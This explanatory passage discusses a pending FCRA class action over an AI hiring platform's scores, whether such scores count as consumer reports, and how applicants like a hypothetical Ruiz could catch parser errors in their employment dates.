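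Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California. Both sides had filed their arguments on the motion to dismiss by 9 July. According to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*, the court cancelled an August hearing and chose to decide on the written arguments. It had not ruled by early October 2026. Denying the motion would only let the case continue. If the courts eventually decide that these scores are consumer reports, employers may have owed notices to people they have already rejected, because the ruling would interpret existing law.

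Such a decision would help against data errors because an applicant bringing an FCRA claim doesn't have to show discrimination. A parser that loses dates equally often for every group could pass a bias audit and still violate a duty of accuracy. But the Act covers reports from outside companies, so it probably wouldn't help Ruiz if her employer used its own points table to score the CVs it received.

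Her employer could still show applicants their data voluntarily, as Thalamus plans to do with its portal for Cortex grades. The company could ask Ruiz to type in her employment dates when she applies and show her any that differ from the dates the parser extracted. She would then see the empty fields before the software scored her. Under the FCRA, a company usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and someone else might have the job by then.
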